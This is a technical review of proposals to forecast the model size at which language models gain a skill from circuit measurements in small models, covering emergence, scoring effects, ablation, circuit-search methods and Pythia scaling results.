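# Forecasting when large models gain a skill from circuit measurements in small models

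## Background: emergent skills, circuits and the forecasting question

Language models gain skills as they get larger, and some skills appear over a narrow range of model sizes. Forecasting from circuit measurements is a proposed method for estimating that range in advance. A circuit is a part of a neural network that can perform one skill by itself. Researchers would look for the smallest circuit for the skill in each of several small models, track how its size changes across them, and use the trend to estimate how large a model must be to have the skill. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks' internal computation produces their behaviour.

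### Scale, loss and skills

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and model size usually means the number of parameters. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, while the smallest model in Pythia, a family that researchers use for experiments, has 14 million. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Size and compute rise together in most model families. One exception, cited in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier model, but used a similar amount of compute.

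Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05. Average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of model size. These "scaling laws" extend over more than seven orders of magnitude and let developers estimate a large model's loss before they train it.

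A skill is much narrower. It is a task with defined inputs, correct outputs and a score, such as adding three-digit numbers or choosing the right form of a verb. Scores on single skills often do not follow the smooth curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) drew attention to this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities. In a well-known case cited in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

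Most later work uses the definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the performance of the smaller models. This leaves open whether some other measurement of the small models could have predicted it better, as forecasting from circuits requires.

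Their examples also show that the threshold depends on the model as well as the skill. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so only at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", since better training data, for instance, may lower it.

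In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer one explanation for how a model's overall loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. They suppose that a network learns discrete chunks of knowledge, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with the most frequently used. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, each new chunk lowers the overall loss by a small and shrinking amount, and the combined effect looks like a smooth power law. A sudden gain in one rare skill therefore barely changes the overall loss. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets and found tentative support for it in large language models.

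### How the score can create the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is scored by exact match, which gives one point if every token is right and zero otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

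| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

As accuracy on single tokens improves modestly and steadily, the model goes from almost always failing on whole answers to often succeeding. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but assuming independence still reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

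They also tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they replaced exact match with a score that counts wrong tokens, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. A larger test set showed that the small models were slightly better than chance, which earlier tests had been too coarse to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

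Wei and colleagues had already measured loss on six emergent tasks in their own paper and found that it improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat. But they noted that this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would jump. Even if a jump comes entirely from how answers are scored, anyone who cares about whole answers still needs to forecast it, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

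The choice of score does not explain every case of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training by testing them on two sets of multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured both accuracy and the probability assigned to the correct option. On both measures, performance began to improve only once the training loss had dropped below a certain level.

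Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on the same mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. In separate experiments on addition, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, and the first successes came at sizes well below the one at which most runs succeeded. A curve drawn from one training run per size can therefore show a sharp jump or a gentle slope by chance.

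Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw the same thing in ordinary language models. They tested ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence. All ten runs solved the task at the two largest sizes, but only some did at the smaller sizes.

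The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence and not others, which seems right on this evidence. For a forecaster the more pressing consequence is that the emergence scale, the model size at which a skill first passes some criterion, has no value until somebody has chosen the criterion. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use for illustration shows how much can hang on the choice. Let the loss per token fall with model size *N* as (*N*/*c*)⁻ᵃ, where *c* and *a* are constants. Exact match on an answer of *L* tokens then reaches a cut-off *q* at

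*N* = *c* · (*L* / ln(1/*q*))^(1/*a*).

If *a* is 0.5, raising the cut-off from 10% to 50% makes the emergence scale eleven times larger, and doubling the answer length makes it four times larger, even though the models are unchanged. A forecaster who has not fixed the score and the cut-off beforehand can nearly always find a pair that makes the forecast come true. The results on random variation suggest also fixing the share of training runs that must pass.

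### Circuits and sufficiency

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a jump in accuracy, whether sharp or smooth, does not establish emergence. They would use the word only where the network has also formed a new and simpler internal organisation that explains the performance. This idea is useful for forecasting even if one doesn't adopt their definition, because if a skill depends on an identifiable mechanism, researchers may be able to measure that mechanism in models whose scores show little sign of the skill.

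The standard example of such a mechanism is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple procedure solves it: list the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

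GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of them, and the main groups match the steps of the procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer "John" away from the attention of a last group, which then copies the remaining name to the output. Because each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

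To test whether these heads could do the task alone, Wang and colleagues ablated all the others, replacing each one's activity with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name is in a given place but removes which name it is. They then measured how strongly the model favoured "Mary" over "John" by taking the difference between the two names' raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model and 3.10, or 87% of that, for the circuit.

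A part of a model is sufficient if it still reaches a stated level of performance when everything outside it is held at uninformative values. The level must be stated because the same 26 heads pass a threshold of 85% and fail one of 90%. A sufficient part may not be necessary. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. If a model contained two complete copies of a mechanism, either would be sufficient, so neither would be necessary. Sufficiency also depends on which components the experimenter leaves running. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. The model's other main components, the multilayer perceptrons that process each position separately, kept running, and the model could not do the task without the later ones. The count of 26 heads therefore covers only one kind of component,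 at one threshold. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is a separate search problem with its own algorithms.

Even in this simple example, whether the model has the skill depends on how it is scored. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of the test sentences, but the average probability it gives to the right name is 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task. With a cut-off of 90%, GPT-2 small has the skill only by the first measure.

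### The forecast and its purpose

The proposed forecast has four steps.

1. **Measure.** In each of several small models from one family, find the smallest circuit that is sufficient for the skill at a threshold fixed in advance, and record its size.
2. **Trend.** Fit a curve to circuit size against model size.
3. **Link.** State a rule that connects circuit size to having the skill. One candidate is that the skill appears once a model devotes as many components to it as the skill requires.
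4. **Predict.** Extend the curve to larger models, find the model size at which it satisfies the rule, and compare that with the size at which the skill actually appears.

For example, suppose a skill requires 40 heads, and models with 10, 40 and 160 million parameters use 5, 10 and 20 heads for it. The number of heads doubles each time the parameter count quadruples, so the skill is forecast to emerge at 640 million parameters.

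The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the first two provide no evidence for it. There is fairly good evidence that skills depend on internal mechanisms. For example, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns that a Pythia model had just learned, inserted them into a slightly earlier version of the same model, and recovered most of the performance on tasks that included indirect object identification. This links the skill to the presence of a mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism's size determines when the skill appears.

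Safety researchers want such forecasts because a developer who learns of a dangerous capability only after training has little time to respond. Schaeffer and colleagues, though sceptical about emergence, describe the worry that larger models might one day acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list predicting capabilities among the field's unsolved problems. They write that a better understanding of how mechanisms form during training could improve predictions of when particular capabilities will appear, and they describe linking small-scale structure inside networks to the larger changes that come with scale as a long-term hope. Early warning, they say, would give companies time to prepare safeguards and governments time to prepare guidance or regulation. Developers also have a commercial reason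 to want forecasts, since they commit money to a large model before they know what it will be able to do.

Sharkey and colleagues also insist that researchers should test interpretability methods against simpler alternatives. Here, those alternatives are forecasts that don't use circuit measurements, such as forecasts based on small models' task scores.

Researchers have worked on finding circuits, comparing them across models and predicting skills from other signals, but using small-model circuits to predict the model size at which a skill emerges, and then testing that prediction, remains a proposal. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective, meaning that researchers analyse a finished mechanism and then look for traces of it in saved earlier versions of the model. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) is a partial exception.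 It fitted constants on five Pythia models and then predicted when six others would form the mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, with a median error of 5%. However, this was a prediction of a moment in training, not of a model size.

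## Measuring the smallest sufficient circuit

The forecast starts by measuring, in each small model, the size of the smallest circuit that is sufficient for the skill. Researchers choose test inputs, decide what to count toward circuit size, ablate everything outside a candidate circuit, and search for the smallest candidate that still passes the test. Each choice affects the measured size, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set of choices.

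In mathematical terms the measurement is a constrained minimisation. Let *E* be the set of all connections in the model, *C* a subset of them, and |*C*| the number of connections in the subset. Let *s*(*C*) be the average score on the skill when the connections in *C* work normally and the rest are ablated. The size of the smallest sufficient circuit is

*K* = min |*C*|, over all *C* ⊆ *E* with *s*(*C*) ≥ *θ*,

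where *θ* is the sufficiency threshold. If the score is a loss, the condition becomes *s*(*C*) ≤ *θ*.

### Inputs, units and ablation

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses subject–verb agreement as one of four tasks for finding circuits in Pythia models. For example, the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and its corrupted partner, "The key on the cabinet", should continue with "is". The two inputs differ only in the subject's number, which determines the correct verb form. The score is the total probability of verb forms that agree with the subject minus the total probability of forms that don't, averaged over 200 sentences.

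The next choice is what to treat as a unit of the circuit. Most studies treat each attention head and each multilayer perceptron (MLP) as a node. Every node adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later nodes take their input from it, so an edge connects almost every node to every later one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under this scheme, Pythia-70m has 1,324 edges and Pythia-1.4b has 80,581.

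Other studies use smaller units, such as single neurons inside an MLP or features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the model's activity using a few active entries from a long list. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) goes down to single weights and counts every nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. The number of available units varies widely by type. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, has 234 heads and MLPs and 239,616 MLP neurons, and the autoencoders that Li and Subramani (2026) applied to it in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have 425,984 features.

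To ablate a unit, researchers replace its activity with zero, with its average activity, or with its activity on the corrupted input. The last method is known as patching. It gives every edge outside the circuit the value it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are", the information that the subject is plural must have come through the circuit.

Gao and colleagues argue against patching because it misses any part of the mechanism that behaves identically on both inputs. One of their tasks asks whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. The variable's name is the same in both inputs of a pair, so patching leaves the name in place everywhere. The search can then leave out the components that carry the name, which makes the resulting circuit too small. Gao and colleagues instead replace each ablated unit's activity with its average over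 the training text. They admit that this is an easier test than using random values from that text, and their circuits do not fully pass the harder test.

A circuit that is sufficient under one kind of ablation may be far from sufficient under another. Bayat Makou and colleagues used patching to find circuits in five Pythia models, and in the four larger models these circuits got 88% to 96% of answers right. When the researchers ablated the rest of the model with averages instead, accuracy across the five models was between 14% and 68%, and with zeros it fell to near chance in the larger models. The choice of ablation seems to matter less when researchers ablate the circuit itself. Li and Subramani did this with circuits made of heads and MLPs, and the losses in accuracy under zero and average ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

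### Three ways to search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a greedy algorithm that starts with the whole model and removes edges. The researcher chooses the graph, the task and a tolerance *τ*. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it patches one incoming edge at a time and measures how much the model's output changes, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the change is smaller than *τ*, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise the algorithm restores it. The remaining edges form the circuit.

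The tolerance *τ* limits the damage from each removal, but the damage accumulates. For Pythia-70m, Bayat Makou and colleagues settled on a tolerance of about 0.0016. After nearly 900 removals, the circuit's output differed from the full model's by 0.24, about 150 times the tolerance. Because *τ* doesn't limit this total difference, a researcher who wants the smallest circuit that meets a given standard has to run ACDC at many tolerances and check each result. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 per model. This takes a lot of compute because ACDC tests edges one at a time. Their whole procedure took about 736 GPU-hours, for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

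*Scoring by gradients.* Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates the importance of all edges together, in a fixed number of passes through the model. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an edge's activity changes:

importance ≈ (clean activity − corrupted activity) × average gradient.

The gradient is averaged over several points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. For example, suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as an edge's activity goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the activity is 0 on the corrupted input and 4 on the clean one, the gradient at the clean input is zero, which wrongly suggests that the edge has no effect. The average gradient is 1/4, and multiplying it by the change in activity, 4, gives the correct importance of 1.

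Tigges and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute value of this estimate and looked for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the full model's score. They used a binary search between one edge and 5% of the model's edges, which tests the size halfway between the limits, discards half the range, and repeats. For a graph of 80,000 edges, this takes about 12 tests.

The speed depends on two assumptions that can fail. Binary search assumes that adding edges never lowers the score, but some heads make the correct answer less likely. Ranking assumes that each edge can be judged separately. If two edges carry the same information, ablating either one alone may change nothing, so both can rank near the bottom even though the skill needs one of them. ACDC avoids this mistake because once it has removed one of the pair, ablating the other has an effect, so it keeps that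 edge. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) gives a similar reason for the weakness of the original version of edge attribution patching, whose linear approximation can miss interactions between components.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task. At equal circuit size, EAP-IG's circuits in the four larger models got between 2% and 15% of answers right, against ACDC's 88% to 96%. To recover half of the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in Pythia-70m, three times as many in Pythia-410m and five times as many in Pythia-1.4b. This comparison covers one task, and the researchers note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average results on a standard benchmark for circuit discovery. But a search method that becomes less efficient in larger models is a serious problem for forecasting,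 because it would make the skill's circuit seem to grow with model size even if the true minimum stayed the same.

*Learned masks.* Gao and colleagues train the choice of circuit directly. They attach a switch to every node and adjust the switches to minimise

task loss + *λ* × (number of nodes switched on).

This objective replaces the constraint in the constrained minimisation with a penalty of *λ* per active node, so a node stays on only if it lowers the task loss by more than *λ*. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth curve during training. Afterwards they adjust the number of nodes until the circuit's loss equals the target, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The results depend heavily on the training settings, which the researchers retune in 256 trial runs for every combination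 of model and task.

In the models Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradients did at every target loss, so sizes from gradient rankings can be well above the minimum. The learned masks still keep some nodes that have almost no effect, which the researchers removed by hand from the three circuits they studied closely. The method minimises the number of nodes, but the researchers report size as the number of edges, and the circuit with the fewest nodes may not have the fewest edges. Before measuring the loss, they also rescale and shift the circuit's outputs to correct its confidence, and they say they are unsure whether this is justified.

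### Why the result is an upper bound

All three searches can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary, even when nothing more can be removed from it. Suppose a model can perform a skill with head A alone or with heads B and C together. A greedy search starts with all three. If it tests A first, it removes A, because B and C are sufficient without it. It can then remove neither B nor C, so it ends with two heads when the smallest circuit has one. If it had tested B first, it would have ended with A. With a chain of a hundred components in place of B and C, the search could end with a circuit a hundred times as large as the smallest one. Real models contain backup mechanisms, such as the heads that took over the copying of names in GPT-2 small. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes the order in which ACDC visits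 components as an important setting.

Many published circuits do not meet even the weaker standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three statistical tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, in networks compiled from a known program, so the true circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

- The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher than each other on a random input.
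- The independence test ablates the circuit and asks whether the remaining score is statistically unrelated to the full model's score, as it should be if the circuit contained everything relevant.
- The minimality test asks whether every edge matters. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. An edge of the original circuit is surplus if removing it has no more effect than that.

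| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (giving a war an end year later than its start year) | fail | fail | fail |

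The induction and docstring circuits, which did best among those found in trained models, come from toy transformers. The greater-than and indirect object circuits come from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those of the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary, but their published sizes are poor estimates of the smallest sufficient size. Even a circuit that passes the minimality test may not be the smallest, because the test removes one edge at a time and cannot detect a smaller circuit made of different edges.

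Checking that a circuit is sufficient takes one evaluation. Proving that it is the smallest means ruling out every smaller set of edges, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional edge. The 1,324 edges of Pythia-70m have about 10³⁹⁸ subsets. Researchers have searched exhaustively only in toy networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe one such search, in small networks trained on logical functions. It found several circuits that made no errors, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

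No efficient method is known for finding the smallest sufficient circuit in an arbitrary network. Suppose each component of a network handles some of the test inputs, and the network answers an input correctly as long as at least one component that handles it is running. The smallest circuit with perfect accuracy is then the smallest group of components that together handle every input. Finding that group is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The general problem includes networks like this one, so it is at least as hard.

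The argument concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. For set cover, a greedy method comes within a known factor of the best answer because each added component helps less as more inputs are covered. Circuits often lack this property, and without it the guarantee does not apply. For example, if a skill needs two steps in sequence, a component that performs the first may add nothing until the component that performs the second is also present.

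Every reported circuit size is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum under the chosen conditions. If the bound were too high by the same factor in every model, the trend across models would keep its shape. The comparison of EAP-IG with ACDC suggests that we cannot assume the factor is the same.

### How well repeated measurements agree

The best evidence on measurement error comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and should then produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a mixed set as a control. For each of the five Pythia models and each of the five word sets, they ran ACDC three times with fresh word sequences, which gave 75 circuits.

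The circuits differed a great deal. The share of edges that appeared in all three circuits from the same set of words was 68% to 73% in Pythia-70m, but only 21% to 27% in Pythia-1.4b. Yet circuits from different runs were interchangeable. On sequences from another run, a circuit's accuracy averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own sequences. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by at least three of the five sets of words recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits, and that different edges are not evidence of a different mechanism. A smaller replication with subject–verb agreement supported the same conclusion.

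For forecasting, the number of edges the search selects matters more than which edges they are. Two runs could return entirely different circuits of the same size without affecting the trend. But circuit size was also unstable, changing by a factor of two to three with each step up or down the tolerance scale. The choice of words had a smaller effect. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the rarest words in the main comparison kept 3.2% of edges, and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. In the worked example in the background section, circuit size doubled each time the parameter count quadrupled. On that trend, an error of a factor of two to three in the required number of components would shift the predicted model size by a factor of four to nine.

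How strictly researchers evaluate a circuit matters even more. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activity. In source-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues say most studies use, a component with even one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. The researchers compared the two methods on the shared core, the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words. The core's accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. The 85-point gap applies only to the core, as the complete circuits did well under edge-level evaluation. Still, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit that used source-level evaluation would accept circuits that are much too small, and would probably make the largest errors in the largest models.

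### How the counting unit changes the number

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are easy to find again but contain much that is not specific to the skill. Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models and found that ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In one model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLPs. A count of heads and MLPs may therefore include many components that the model would need for almost any task. Neuron circuits are more specific to the task but harder to find again, because the neurons that mattered varied greatly from one example of a task to the next.

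In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani's circuits contained an average of 226 learned features or 2,242 neurons, and removing either set did similar damage. The tenfold difference is not evidence that a skill needs ten times as many neurons as features, because the researchers did not search for the smallest set that passed a sufficiency threshold. For each example, they took the top-scoring 10% of units, and they kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. They drew the 10% from all 239,616 neurons, but only from the features that responded differently to the clean and corrupted inputs, of which there were between about 10,700 and 31,100. The neuron circuits therefore started with roughly 8 to 22 times as many candidates, which could account for much of the difference. The feature count also omits the 6% to 53% of variation in the model's activity, depending on the layer, that the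 autoencoders failed to capture and that remained in the model throughout.

The size of a circuit also depends on where in the MLP researchers read the neurons. An MLP first computes many neuron activations and then compresses them into a shorter output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for subject–verb agreement circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, once using the activations and once using the outputs. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs. With a better attribution method called RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's performance.

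The attribution method also affects which units the search finds. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number of units in at least one of them. Circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Some studies also leave certain units running without counting them. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) kept all features in the embedding and first layer of Pythia-70m and in the first three layers of Gemma-2-2B, because those layers seemed to do little more than recognise words. Reproducing the full model's behaviour took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. Exempting the early layers is reasonable within each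 model, but it means the two counts cover different parts of the network.

Researchers can also report circuit size as either a number of edges or a share of the model's edges. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but only an eighth as many edges, because it has fewer layers and heads. The same number of edges is therefore a much larger share of Pythia-1b. How circuit size changes as models grow can depend on which measure a researcher plots.

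### Relative and absolute thresholds

Tigges and colleagues used a relative threshold, 80% of the full model's score, while Gao and colleagues used an absolute one, a loss of 0.15 whatever the full model achieves. These measure different quantities, and the choice between them can determine whether a circuit appears to grow with model size. Suppose a small model scores 2 on a skill and a large one scores 4, and each head in either circuit contributes 0.2. At a relative threshold of 80%, the small model's circuit must reach 1.6, which takes 8 heads, and the large model's must reach 3.2, which takes 16. At an absolute threshold of 1.6, both circuits need 8 heads.

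A relative threshold helps show how many components a model uses to reach its own level of performance. This is close to the skill's allocated size, the number of components that a model of a given size uses for the skill. An absolute threshold gives the required size, the number of components needed to reach a fixed standard. The forecasting rule suggested in the background section compares the allocated size with the required size, so it needs both measurements.

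Each type of threshold has a weakness in small models. A relative threshold sets a very low standard when the full model performs poorly. On the copying task, Pythia-70m got only 30% of answers right for the rarest words in the main comparison, so a circuit could meet an 80% relative threshold by getting 24% right. An absolute threshold avoids this, but a model that lacks the skill may contain no circuit that passes, and then there is no size to record.

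"80%" can itself mean two things. Arora and colleagues measure faithfulness from the score that remains when everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (*s*(*C*) − *s*(∅)) / (*s*(*M*) − *s*(∅)),

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. With patching, the empty circuit behaves as if it had received the corrupted input, so it may prefer the wrong answer. If the full model scores 3 and the empty circuit scores −3, then 80% of the model's score is 2.4, but a faithfulness of 80% requires only 1.8.

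ACDC usually uses a different measure, the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. A circuit that performs the skill better than the model therefore scores worse than one that matches the model. This makes sense for explaining a model, but is less suitable for finding the smallest part of it that can perform the skill.

Even a careful study can produce circuit sizes that aren't comparable across models. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate tolerance for each Pythia model, and the circuits they used to choose it had a KL divergence of 0.24 in Pythia-70m and 0.50 in Pythia-1.4b. This was adequate for their question about differences within each model, but using the same tolerances to measure a trend across models would hold the larger model's circuit to a looser standard.

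### What a measurement must specify

Before anyone compares circuit sizes across models, each measurement needs to state:

- the clean and corrupted inputs, and the score;
- the unit, including where in a layer the researchers read it, whether they count the same unit separately at each position in the text, and which units they leave running without counting;
- whether the size is a number of nodes, a number of edges or a share of the model;
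- the replacement value used for ablation;
- the threshold, whether it is relative or absolute, and any rescaling of the circuit's outputs;
- the search method, its settings and how much computation it received;
- whether only the selected edges stayed active during evaluation, and whether the test inputs were separate from those used in the search;
- the number of repeated runs and the range of sizes they gave.

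The definitions and the threshold should be identical for every model in the series. Even with identical settings, a search may come closer to the minimum in a small model than in a large one. Running two different searches on every model and keeping the smaller passing circuit would tighten the upper bound on the minimum size. The true circuits of compiled networks, like those Shi and colleagues used in their tests, are known, so researchers could build such networks at several sizes and measure whether a search overestimates circuit size more as the network grows.

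## How circuit size changes as models grow

The second step of the forecast fits a curve to circuit sizes from several models in one family. Two studies of Pythia models provide such sizes. One reports that circuits contain more components as models grow, and the other that circuits make up a rapidly shrinking share of the model. Both can be true if the model grows faster than the circuit, but neither study gives a trend line that a forecaster could use as it stands.

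### Node counts in four tasks

Tigges and colleagues studied indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, the greater-than task and a pronoun task, in which the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" and not "she". They tested models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 154 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They searched for circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, because larger ones would have required too much compute. For each model and task, they averaged the circuit's number of nodes (attention heads and MLPs) over all checkpoints, then correlated that average with model size.

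The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect object identification and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. These are weak evidence for a trend because Pythia has only six models in this range. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for greater-than does. Forecasters also can't use a correlation alone to predict how many nodes the next model will use, because it measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is.

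The averages include early checkpoints, where the model performs badly and the circuits, according to Tigges and colleagues, are generally not meaningful. Node counts also fluctuated during training, sometimes a great deal, with no clear pattern by model or task. The smallest model, Pythia-70m, never learned indirect object identification. Its circuit for that task has the fewest nodes, but only had to reach 80% of a poor score. Part of the correlation therefore comes from comparing a model that lacks the skill with models that have it.

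The search limit may also have contributed. The search considered circuits of up to 5% of a model's edges, so larger models had a higher limit. If we count edges as Bayat Makou and colleagues do, the limit is 66 edges in Pythia-70m, 573 in Pythia-160m and 4,029 in Pythia-410m. Suppose a skill needs 200 edges in every model. The search would record 200 edges for the two larger models but only 66 for Pythia-70m, too few to meet the search's threshold. Circuit size would then appear to grow with model size even though the skill needed the same number of edges in each model.

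Whether this happened probably depends on the task. For agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits of about 30 edges in Pythia-70m, well under the limit, so the limit is unlikely to explain that correlation. The limit's effect on greater-than is less clear. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used the same search method, EAP-IG, on two versions of a model with 156 nodes. At 95% faithfulness, the greater-than circuits had 2,000 edges in one version and 8,000 in the other, or 6% and 25% of the total. Circuits at 80% faithfulness would be smaller, but perhaps not always below 5% in the smallest models. Repeating the search without the limit would settle the question.

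### A stable algorithm and similar timing

The number of nodes changed, but the method of solving the task mostly stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160m identifies indirect objects and found three steps similar to those in GPT-2 small. One difference is that some of the heads that write the answer help by suppressing the repeated name instead of copying the right one. For each step, they measured the share of the total effect that came from the expected heads. If a different method had taken over, this share would have dropped because unidentified heads would have produced more of the effect. It stayed stable through training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The shares were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

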